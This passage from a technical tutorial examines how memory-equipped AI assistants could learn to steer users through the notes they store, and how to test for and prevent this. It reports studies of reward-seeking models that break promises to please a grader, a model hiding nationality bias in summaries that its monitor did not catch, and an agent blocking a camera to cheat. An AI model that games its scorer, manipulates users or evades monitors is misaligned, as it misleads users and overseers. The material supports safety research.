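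Reward-seeking matters especially here. A reward-seeker is a model that forms beliefs about what its scorer rewards and acts on them. This is hard to detect in ordinary training, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically as long as the scorer rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader (the program that scores outputs) rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies then differ in the direction of what each believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

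They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. The task forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a piece of work:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

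The average tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding evaluations also rose over the run. These evaluations involved harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

A reward-seeking chat assistant would respond to the credit edges it believes exist, and those beliefs may be wrong. If it had read OpenAI's promise to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, it might plant notes to please its users next month, even if the training program credited each score only to the conversation being scored. This is an extrapolation, since Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and stress that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might reason about graders in coding, where it encounters them often, but rely on simple habits in ordinary chat.

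The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives some reason to expect the trait to spread between contexts. It tracks two ways of earning reward across many training environments: reasoning about the grader and using skills specific to each task. If reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills, adding more varied environments makes it more likely to become dominant, even if it is rare at first. The post says its assumptions, including a strict division of all behaviour into these two kinds, may be unrealistic.

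The evidence from real models is also mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a participant in an AI safety training course, repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers. Inspecting a given assistant's training program can settle whether the credit edge exists, but finding out what the model has come to pursue takes experiments on the model itself.

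## Systems that reward a memory write for later results

In some published systems, the training program clearly includes the credit edge because the researchers added it on purpose. As Step 4 explained, per-conversation reward gives a model no incentive to store useful notes for next time. Labelling the right memory operation by hand would be impractical for thousands of conversations. It is easier to ask a question later, score whether the stored notes helped answer it, and use that score to train the write.

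### Memory-R1, step by step

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains two language models, a Memory Manager that edits the store and an Answer Agent that reads from it. In one example, a man says he has adopted a dog called Buddy and later mentions a second dog, Scout. An untrained manager treated the second statement as a correction, so it deleted Buddy and added Scout. The trained manager combined both dogs in one note.

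The training data come from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues between fictional people, with questions about what they said. The manager learns as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary store from earlier turns of a dialogue.
2. A language model extracts new information from the current turn, and the system retrieves related notes.
3. The manager chooses to add a note, update one, delete one or do nothing (a "no-op"), and writes any new text.
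4. The program applies the operation and gives the resulting store to the Answer Agent, whose weights are frozen.
5. The Answer Agent answers a question linked to that turn. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.
6. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to make the manager's operation more or less likely.

To draw this in the common notation, treat the dialogue as conversation 1 and the question as conversation 2. The write is the decision, with information links from $Q_1$ and $K_1$, and the path is

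$$W_1 \to M_2 \to K_2 \to A_2 \to S_2 \to G_1$$

Conversation 1 has no score of its own, so $G_1 = S_2$. The reference answer is an extra chance node with an arrow into $S_2$. The graph meets all three parts of the condition from Step 4 (write, use and credit), so it admits a control incentive on the memory store. The imputed policy here also describes the actual system, because the frozen Answer Agent follows a fixed rule.

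The diagram has no user state, reaction or rating. The dialogues were complete before training began, so nothing the manager writes can change what a person says next. The manager doesn't write their replies either. Training can therefore teach it what to record, but not how to get a person to say something convenient.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, a separate judging model marked 62.7% of the trained system's answers correct, compared with 45.7% for Mem0, which uses the same four operations without training. Much of the gain came from training the answering model, since the score was only 47.8% when that model was untrained. A version trained to imitate GPT-5 instead of learning from the reward scored 58.8%, so the reward added about 4 points over imitation.

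### Dividing the credit among many writes

A memory store may be built from hundreds of writes, while a later answer depends on one or two of them. The systems that followed Memory-R1 differ mainly in how they divide credit for the answer among the writes.

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) gives every write equal credit for later results. A model reads a long sequence of texts and updates the store after each one. A frozen model then answers questions from the final store, and its accuracy becomes part of the reward for every write in the sequence, useful or not. Each write also receives local rewards for valid function calls and for content that another model judges sensible. When the researchers removed the content reward, the average validation score fell from 0.619 to 0.543, which suggests that a shared later score is a weak signal by itself.

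*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the store after every conversation, using five questions that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in advance about that conversation's content and its links to earlier notes. These questions stand in for conversation 2, so the credit edge remains but training doesn't require a real later conversation. MemBuilder keeps four types of memory and quadruples the weight on updates for the type the system retrieved most while answering. When only one conversation in eight produced a reward, accuracy on LoCoMo was 80.9%, below the 81.7% of a model that had only imitated expert writes.

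Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, combine questions about each chunk of text with a final test on the whole history. They trace the final score back to the writes that produced the retrieved notes. For write $t$ out of $T$, the share is

$$(1-\beta)\frac{r}{T} + \beta N_t$$

where $r$ is the final score and $N_t$ is the part of it that the formula attributes to notes from write $t$. For each question, the notes retrieved for it split its score equally. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose there are four writes and one question, which the system answers correctly using a note from write 1 and a note from write 3. Then $N_1 = N_3 = 0.5$. Writes 1 and 3 each get $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.375$, and the other two get 0.125 each.

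This rule credits retrieval, which is only a rough sign of usefulness. If the system retrieves an irrelevant note alongside the right one, both get the same credit. The diagram therefore needs an arrow $K_2 \to G_1$, because a write can be rewarded for being retrieved even if it doesn't improve the answer. Fine-Mem retrieves notes by matching keywords, so a model could in principle learn to fill its notes with words that match many questions. A separate reward for a compact store discourages this.

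Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, train a model to write memories inside several existing memory systems. The training program divides each history into chunks of about ten turns and handles up to five chunks at a time, which it calls a window:

1. The program makes eight copies of the current store, or "memory bank".
2. The model works through the window once for each copy, making different choices each time.
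3. A frozen model answers questions from each of the eight resulting stores, and a frozen judge scores the answers.
4. The writes for each chunk receive a score for how well the store preserves that chunk's facts, plus credit for what those facts contributed to questions spanning several chunks, minus a penalty if the store grew too much.
5. Training compares the eight runs chunk by chunk, so one run can supply the best writes for chunk 2 and another the best for chunk 4.
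6. The store with the highest total score becomes the starting point for the next window, and the program discards the other seven.

A write in one window therefore changes what the model reads in the next, but it gets no credit from the next window's scores. Fei and colleagues list this as a limitation. In the diagram, credit edges connect chunks within a window, and only the write edge crosses from one window to the next. Choosing the best store doesn't supply the missing credit, because the choice uses only the current window's scores.

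Starting all eight runs from the same store also helps avoid the problem in Step 6, where Q-learning credited the present action with the benefit of an earlier one. A good inherited store raises all eight scores, so its effect mostly cancels out when the runs are compared. This protection is complete only for the first chunk of a window, because each run then continues with the store its own writes produced.

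Credit can still go to the wrong write. The questions come after the whole window, so if the writes for chunk 3 erase a fact from chunk 1, the score for chunk 1 falls and the score for chunk 3 may not change.

| System | How a write gets credit | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, Yan and colleagues | Full score on a linked question | 62.7% on LoCoMo | Mem0: 45.7% |
| Mem-α, Wang and colleagues | Same final score for every write, plus local rewards | 0.592 on MemoryAgentBench | Simple retrieval: 0.532 |
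| MemBuilder, Shen and colleagues | Score after each conversation, with more weight on the most-retrieved type | 84.2% on LoCoMo | Claude 4.5 Sonnet writing in the same system: 82.6%; MIRIX, an untrained memory system: 77.5% |
| Fine-Mem, Ma and colleagues | Score for its own chunk, plus a share of the final score based on retrieval | 0.664 on MemoryAgentBench | Mem-α: 0.592 |
| Hy-Memory, Fei and colleagues | Score for its own chunk, plus credit for facts used in wider questions | 55.5% across four memory systems | Claude Opus 5: 54.6%; its own base model: 47.7% |

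The two LoCoMo results are not directly comparable, because MemBuilder used the much stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer the questions. MemBuilder scored 81.1% when its own trained 4-billion-parameter model answered them. The Mem-α figures here come from *Fine-Mem*, where the averages match the individual scores, because some averages printed in *Mem-α* don't. Hy-Memory's lead over Claude Opus 5 comes mostly from one of the four memory systems, and on two others the gap is 0.02 points or less. Its gain over its base model is much larger, but that gain also includes the effect of an earlier stage of learning from a stronger model.

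### Accuracy and approval as later scores

In all five systems, the later score measures whether an answer is right, and the safety verdict depends heavily on this choice. In the running example, steering beat a plain answer at $\lambda = 1$ because the note "prefers encouragement" raised the expected rating in conversation 2 from 0.60 to 0.80. Suppose the question in conversation 2 is instead which country the user's business is in, and $S_2$ is 1 for a correct answer. The note about encouragement doesn't help answer it, so a plain answer beats steering by 0.10 at every $\lambda$. A note that records the country would raise the score.

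Both scoring rules admit a control incentive on the store. They differ in what happens after the later reply:

- Accuracy: $A_2 \to S_2$, with the reference answer as the other input to the score.
- Approval: $A_2 \to Y_2 \to F_2 \to S_2$.

An accuracy score gives the model an incentive to store facts that later questions will ask about, and a false note lowers its reward whenever a question is about the same subject. An approval score would give it an incentive to store whatever makes the user easier to please. Such a note can be true, like the one in Step 4 about a user who rewards flattery, but a false note could also raise the score if it led the later reply to flatter her.

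The accuracy score is safer partly because the conversations are fixed. Suppose a company also used the later score to train the replies, and took its test questions from the resulting conversations. If the assistant coaxed a user into saying she prefers encouragement, "encouragement" would become the correct answer to a question about her preferences. The reference answer would then depend on $A_1$, and the assistant could gain by making its users simpler to describe. This resembles Russell's worry about recommenders that make people more predictable.

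Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a fact belongs in the store. A model that earns reward only for recall does best by keeping everything. Fei and colleagues counter this with "trap" questions, whose correct answer is that the store has no such record. The training set has 8,599 traps and 164,576 recall questions. One trap checks that the model has not saved the assistant's generic encouragement. The traps target filler such as greetings and vague praise, so they would not discourage the model from storing something the user would rather keep private.

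Even among scores meant to measure correctness, the choice of scorer affects behaviour. Yan and colleagues tried training the Answer Agent on a judging model's verdict instead of exact match. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 57.5% to 63.6%, but overlap with the reference answers fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the answers became wordier. When asked whether two men had studied together, the model trained on exact match answered "Yes", while the one trained on the judge's verdict added an explanation about an online programming group. Both answers were right, so the change was harmless, but it shows how quickly training shifts a model's answers towards what the scorer rewards.

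### Scores based on preferences

Some systems are harder to classify because they score how well the assistant serves a user's preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) rewards replies that match a preference recorded in the dataset. This is still an accuracy score, even though the facts are about taste, because the model can't change the recorded preferences.

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains a model to write a note at the end of a conversation. A judging model checks whether the note covers every preference that a simulated user insisted on, without inventing any. The note is meant to help in later conversations, but its score comes from the one that just ended. The path is $W_1 \to S_1 \to G_1$, so training gives the note no credit for anything that happens in conversation 2.

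*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures satisfaction in a later conversation, which is closer to approval. But it uses fixed rules to compute satisfaction from violations, such as an answer that is too long or in the wrong language, so flattery wouldn't raise the score.

Later feedback can also affect what a system writes to memory without changing the model's weights. *AdaMem* (Chen, 2026) uses periodic feedback to revise written instructions about what to store for each kind of interaction. This raised average question-answering accuracy from 80.0% with Mem0 to 84.35%, with 9% less stored memory. An analyst who looked only for weight updates would miss this path from later feedback to the instructions for writing memory.

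### Reward models that judge memory use

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) bases its score on real users' opinions of how an assistant used their memories. Eighty-seven participants supplied profiles of themselves and questions from their ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one reply with nine retrieved memories and one without any. Participants chose the reply they would rather receive.

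With ordinary instructions, the reply with memories won 38.7% of comparisons and the other reply won 41.9%. When the model was told to use memories as much as possible, the reply with memories won 34.6% and the other reply won 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

They then trained a reward model to predict the choices from 12 features of the replies and memories. On 291 pairs with a clear preference, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a language model asked to judge directly and 55.0% for always choosing the reply without memories. An existing reward model favoured the reply with memories in 81.1% of pairs, while participants favoured it in 45.0%. A developer who used that model as the later score would therefore reward memories for appearing in replies more often than users want.

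This score falls between a measure of accuracy and a measure of approval. Like a thumbs-up, it measures what people like, and its two largest weights favour more headings and longer replies. But it is more informative about memory use than a rating of one reply alone, because participants could compare each reply with one that ignored their memories, and the model learned to penalise unwarranted assumptions about the user. It doesn't measure whether a reply served the user well in the long run, since each participant judged single replies and no later conversation followed.

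Using the reward model to train memory writes would also add the arrow $K_2 \to S_2$, a risk described in Step 4, because one of the model's features measures how relevant the retrieved notes are to the question without considering either reply. Notes that merely look relevant could therefore raise the score. The researchers have tested the reward model only on existing replies and leave its use in training to future work.

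### What is known about deployed assistants

It isn't publicly known whether ChatGPT or Claude uses either kind of later score to train memory. OpenAI's June 2026 post on dreaming gives three aims for memory: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and staying current. Its tests resemble accuracy scores. One checks whether the model correctly uses facts about the user, and another checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. But the "reward" in the post is part of an evaluation, as Step 1 noted, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses that reward in training.

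In 2025, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, which suggests it would reward approval, but it didn't say which replies or memory writes would get the credit. Anthropic's help pages describe what Claude stores but not how training scores it.

More is known about Hy-Memory because Tencent has released the model's weights and described its rewards. Anyone can now build an assistant whose memory writer learned from a later accuracy score, although the release doesn't show which products use the model.

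Other companies could probably afford to do the same. Memory-R1 needed only 152 training questions, and MemBuilder's reinforcement learning took about 70 hours on 32 GPUs. If an assistant's training is undisclosed, the analyst should therefore include the credit edge and work through both the approval version and the accuracy version.

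## Step 7: Change the design and test the change

The path from the first reply to its credited return has three parts: write, use and credit. If the check in Step 6 finds a leak, or if a developer credits later scores on purpose and then finds the assistant steering, the developer can cut any of these parts. The developer can also keep a reward for good notes but base it on something other than the later score.

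| Remedy | Change to the diagram | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write | Removes $A_1 \to W_1$ or $W_1 \to M_2$ | A memory process that reads only the user's messages | Worse notes, or none |
| Restricted reads | Weakens $M_2 \to K_2$ | Retrieving only closely related notes | Loses helpful notes too |
| No credit | Removes $S_2 \to G_1$ | Per-conversation reward with prompt ratings | No reward for remembering well |
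| Credit by another route | Replaces $S_2$ in $G_1$ with a different quantity | Path-specific objectives, overseer approval | Needs a simulator or a good overseer |

### Cutting the write or the read

A developer who wants to keep memory could let the background process read only the user's messages. This removes the arrow $A_1 \to W_1$, although a reply can still change what the user says next.

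Unfortunately, the same arrow also carries the assistant's corrections into the store. Bensal and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 adopted a user's mistaken moral view in 5.7% of cases when its context included the whole earlier chat, and in 41.2% when it instead included notes from Mem0, which extracts mostly from the user's messages. When they relabelled the assistant's messages so that Mem0 would extract from them too, the rate fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. Neither change reduced accuracy on a test of factual recall.

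They tried these fixes only on Mem0, and the relabelling was crude, since the resulting notes often presented the assistant's correction as part of the user's view. The result is still a good reason to keep the arrow and look for a remedy elsewhere.

Restricting reads has the trade-off described in Step 3, where a stricter filter blocked both harmful and helpful memories. It also leaves the incentive in place. If a filter blocks the note "prefers encouragement" half the time, the gain from the note halves and the threshold $\lambda^*$ rises from 0.625 to 1.25. Steering could still increase total reward over many later conversations.

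### Path-specific objectives

Per-conversation reward leaves out all of the first reply's effects on later conversations, good or bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a more selective rule, under which training includes the later score but computes it as if the reply had not affected one chosen part of the world.

The paper calls that part the delicate state. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. A memory store seems to be another, because nobody can specify exactly which notes about a user are the right ones, and one well-chosen line can distort many later replies.

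Let $a$ be the reply, $\bar a$ a default reply, $Z$ the delicate state and $\pi$ the policy imputed to later decisions. Up to a constant, the objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total utility when the assistant gives reply $a$ but the delicate state takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$. With the memory store as the delicate state and full credit for the second score, this becomes

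$$G_1(a) = S_1(a) + S_2\big(a, M_2(\bar a)\big)$$

This is the nested counterfactual that the definition of a control incentive uses to detect an incentive, and here training maximises it. $M_2(\bar a)$ does not depend on the actual reply, so no path runs from that reply through the store to $G_1$, and the control incentive on the store disappears.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. An assistant trained like this would still use the notes it finds, but it would gain nothing by planting them. *Human Control* (2023) points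 out that an older proposal for safe shutdown has the same form, because the agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction while disregarding its own influence on whether the instruction comes.

**The default.** The designer has to choose what the store would have contained. The paper suggests three ways, which for a memory store could look like this:

- A trusted older assistant answers the same message, and the memory process writes from that transcript.
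- A fixed rule predicts how the store normally changes.
- The store stays as it was when conversation 1 began.

Whichever default the designer picks, it must not depend on the actual reply, even indirectly. In the running example, the choice does not affect the ranking of replies, because any given store adds the same amount to every reply's total. The choice matters when a reply's effect depends on what the store contains. Suppose the assistant tells a user that next time she can ask for "the usual", and a note records what that means. If the calculation assumes the old store, which lacks the note, the second conversation goes badly in the calculation, and training discourages a good arrangement.

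The objective blocks only the paths that the designer names. If the memory store is the only delicate state, the reply still gets credit for $S_2$ through the user state $H_2$, so the assistant could gain by making the user more dependent on it. Treating $H_2$ as delicate too blocks that path, but then the reply gets no credit for $S_2$, and the result is the same as per-conversation reward but takes more work. The extra work is worthwhile only if the designer can separate effects on the user that deserve credit, such as what she has learned about business plans, from those that don't.

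### Are the side effects harmless?

Removing the incentive makes the assistant safe only if the effects it still has on the store, without being motivated to have them, do little harm. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a state stable if it meets this condition. It compares a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable.

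The paper tested the objective on the simulated news recommender from Step 6, with users' preferences as the delicate state. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted, but they also drifted when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see.

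Memory stores look unstable in a similar way, since the notes in the experiments by Bensal and colleagues increased sycophancy even though no training was involved. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader, more conservative notion of incentive because the definition of a control incentive treats some influence that results from optimisation as an accidental side effect.

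### Why experiments can't fully measure the objective

The path-specific objective requires the score that would result if the user received one reply but the store held what another reply would have produced. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain why no experiment that sets only the treatment and the mediator (here, the reply and the store) can measure this score. To find out what store the default reply would produce for a particular user, one has to give her that reply, and then she can't receive the other one in the same conversation.

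One can instead combine averages from users who received different replies, using what statisticians call the mediation formula:

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}[G_1 \mid a, m]\; P(m \mid \bar a)$$

For steering at full credit, with a plain answer as the default, this gives $0.1 \times 1.40 + 0.9 \times 1.20 = 1.22$. The formula is correct only if no hidden factor links the store one reply would produce to the score the other reply would earn. Such a factor could easily exist if, for example, users who volunteer their preferences after a plain answer also tend to enjoy a personal question. The formula could then be wrong, and even an experiment that randomised both the reply and the store might not reveal the error.

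Robins and colleagues get around this by splitting the treatment into parts. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes measures the effect of smoking with the blood-pressure route blocked.

A chat product can do something similar quite easily, because the reply is text that the program sends to two places. The program can show the real reply to the user, give a default reply to the memory process, and measure this combination directly, as long as nothing else carries the real reply into the memory store.

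Her next message may do that. If the process also reads her answer, the score needs her answer to the reply she saw, while the store needs her answer to the default reply. She can't give both answers. Her answer is then what *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls a recanting witness, a variable that lies on both a path the analyst is counting and a path the analyst is excluding. According to *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020), splitting the treatment doesn't cleanly isolate the mediator's effect in this situation. The problem remains unsolved in general, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still needs stronger assumptions to identify these effects.

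Simulated users avoid the problem because the program can replay a user from the same starting point with the same random numbers, but the estimate is then only as accurate as the simulation.

### MONA: approval in place of the later score

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does not use the later score at all. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action on its immediate reward $r^I$ plus an approval reward $r^A$, which is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later:

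$$\pi(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \big(r^I(s, \pi(s)) + r^A(s, \pi(s))\big)$$

For the chat assistant, this means $G_1 = S_1 + R_1$, where $R_1$ is the approval. The overseer can read the user's messages, the reply and the proposed note, but must decide before conversation 2, so no path runs from the reply through $M_2$ to $G_1$. Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version with the path criterion from Step 4. The assistant still has a control incentive on the approval, so it can gain by writing notes that merely look useful to the overseer.

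One of their experiments closely resembles a memory store. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps:

1. The model read an invented loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. A second model penalised any reference to it.
2. The first model then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the loan. It scored +1 if the decision matched the correct label and −1 if not.

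The researchers had set the labels to match nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The best possible average without using nationality was therefore $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the decision's score to the summary as well. The model scored well above 0.4 and was almost never penalised. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone when making the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. MONA used the same rewards but trained the summary only on the penalty. Its score levelled off at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

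The summary works like a note the model leaves for itself, and the monitor did not detect the code in it. Inspecting stored notes for manipulation may therefore be a poor substitute for removing the credit.

### How the approval can go wrong

In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its score was used as the approval for the summary. The model again made hidden use of nationality, because the tone of the summary could sway the frozen copy too. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

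This is awkward for the memory systems in the previous section, most of which reward a memory write based on the answers a frozen model later gives. Scoring those answers for accuracy limits the reward for writing a misleading note. If a developer replaced accuracy with user ratings, the frozen model would offer little protection against such notes.

MONA has other drawbacks. The assistant can't learn to write a useful kind of note if the overseer doesn't recognise that it's useful, and somebody has to build the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery that wins a thumbs-up in conversation 1. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones.

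An imperfect overseer can also produce a result that only looks safe. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a grid world from the original MONA paper, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the agent in the best run never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

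That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned enough to cheat. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

### A third reply: saving a useful fact

So far in the running example, the assistant could only give a plain answer or steer. Suppose it can also ask which country the business is in, and the memory process saves the answer. The question takes up a little of the reply, so $S_1$ is 0.68. The saved answer improves later advice, so the expected $S_2$ is also 0.68. The table compares the designs, with a plain answer as the default for the path-specific objective and an approval of 0.05 for the useful note.

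| Objective | Plain | Useful fact | Steer | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-conversation reward | **0.70** | 0.68 | 0.60 | Plain |
| Full credit ($\lambda = 1$) | 1.32 | 1.36 | **1.38** | Steer |
| Path-specific objective | **1.32** | 1.30 | 1.22 | Plain |
| Per-conversation reward plus approval | 0.70 | **0.73** | 0.60 | Useful fact |

Per-conversation reward and the path-specific objective both stop the steering, but they also stop the assistant from asking about the country. This is the drawback from Step 4: cutting the credit removes the reason to remember well along with the reason to manipulate. (The two rows differ by a constant 0.62, because this example has no user route.)

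The overseer can tell the two notes apart because it reads them, and its approval can be somewhat inaccurate here without changing which reply scores highest. The useful note scores higher than a plain answer with any approval above 0.02, and steering beats the useful note only if the overseer overrates steering by more than 0.13. But if the overseer rewarded each reply by its measured gain in $S_2$ over a plain answer, the totals would be 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76, and steering would again score highest.

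Partial credit can also make the useful note the best option. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 1.01, 1.02 and 0.99. The useful note is best for any $\lambda$ between 1/3 and 0.8, because it gives up less reward in the current conversation than steering does and also gains less in later ones. Relying on this range would be risky, because the range depends on numbers that a developer is unlikely to know, and crediting many later conversations can push the total weight above 0.8.

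### Testing the new design

Reading the training code can show where the credit should go. To check where it goes in practice, a developer can train copies of the assistant and compare how they behave in first conversations:

1. Build simulated users who each have two conversations, and connect them to the product's real memory process.
2. Train several copies of the assistant with live writes, so that whatever conversation 1 stores is available in conversation 2.
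3. Train the same number of copies with discarded writes. The program deletes what conversation 1 stored and supplies notes from an untrained copy instead.
4. Give every trained copy the same new set of first conversations. Record how often it steers, which notes result and how users rate the replies.

The prompts must be identical in both arms, so that the model can't tell in conversation 1 whether its writes will survive. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) makes a similar comparison with AI agents. It permits the same action in two versions of a task, one where the action helps and one where it is useless, so that a difference in behaviour reflects usefulness and not permission. The simulated users should carry their own memories of conversation 1 in both arms or in neither. Otherwise the comparison mixes the store route with the user route.

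**Swapping stores.** Discarding writes changes what the assistant reads in conversation 2, which could affect training by itself. A third arm avoids this by exchanging stores between simulated users, so that one user continues with the notes from another's first conversation. The assistant still reads the kind of notes it writes, but a reply can no longer raise its own user's later score. The two users need similar profiles, or the notes will be so obviously wrong that the assistant learns to ignore them. This arm applies context swapping only to the store. The original form of context swapping failed in a lifelike simulation, so this arm is better used as a diagnostic than as a fix.

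**Varying λ.** A few more runs with live writes should use known values of $\lambda$, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. If the simulation matches the running example, the assistant should learn to give plain answers at $\lambda = 0$, ask useful questions at $\lambda = 0.5$ and steer at $\lambda = 1$. The runs at $\lambda = 1$ are the most important, because they show whether the test can detect steering. If the assistant doesn't learn to steer even when training rewards it, its good behaviour under the new design is very weak evidence that the design works.

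### How many conversations the test needs

If one version always answers plainly and the other always steers, the share of positive ratings in first conversations falls from 0.70 to 0.60. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real drop), the number of rated conversations in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(0.70 - 0.60)^2} \approx 357$$

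where $\bar p = 0.65$ is the average of the two shares. This is about twice the 180 in Step 5, which would detect a real drop only about half the time. If the second version steers in only half its conversations, the drop is 0.05 and each arm needs nearly 1,400.

These numbers apply when each user contributes one conversation, and they include only rated conversations. Real users seldom rate a conversation, though simulated users can always do so. If one real conversation in a thousand received a rating, collecting 357 ratings would take 357,000 conversations.

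Counting notes is far more efficient. Steering raises the probability of the note "prefers encouragement" from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference we could detect in a few dozen conversations. The ratings are still useful for measuring how much worse steering makes the first conversation for the user.

More conversations can't make up for training only one copy per arm. They would show that the two models behave differently, but the difference could come from chance in training. Farquhar and colleagues used five training runs per method in the loan experiment and ten in another, which seems a reasonable minimum.

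### Interpreting the results

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Copies steer with live writes, but not with discarded or swapped ones | The later effects of notes reach the training of the first reply | Which leak is responsible, such as a late rating or a value function |
| Copies steer in all three arms | Steering pays within conversation 1, or the model did it before training | That there is no leak as well |
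| Copies steer with live and swapped writes, but not with discarded ones | Assistants may be learning from a shared pool of notes, or reading their own kind of notes may matter | That any reply gains from its own note |
| No copies steer, but the runs at $\lambda = 1$ do | The new design removes the incentive, or makes it too weak to matter here | How the assistant behaves with real users or after longer training |
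| No copies steer, even at $\lambda = 1$ | Nothing about the design | Whether a stronger model would steer |

A developer who gets the fourth result still has to check the release process, because an A/B test could select for steering unless it assigns a version to each conversation separately.

The notes also need a separate test for side effects. The benchmark should include both mistaken and correct user beliefs, because the same notes can mislead the assistant or help it. Bensal and colleagues found that when the simulated user had been right, Mem0's notes corrected about 87% of the model's wrong answers on moral questions. The benchmark should also include questions that can't be answered without the notes, as the one from Pulipaka and colleagues does, so that an assistant can't pass by ignoring its memory.
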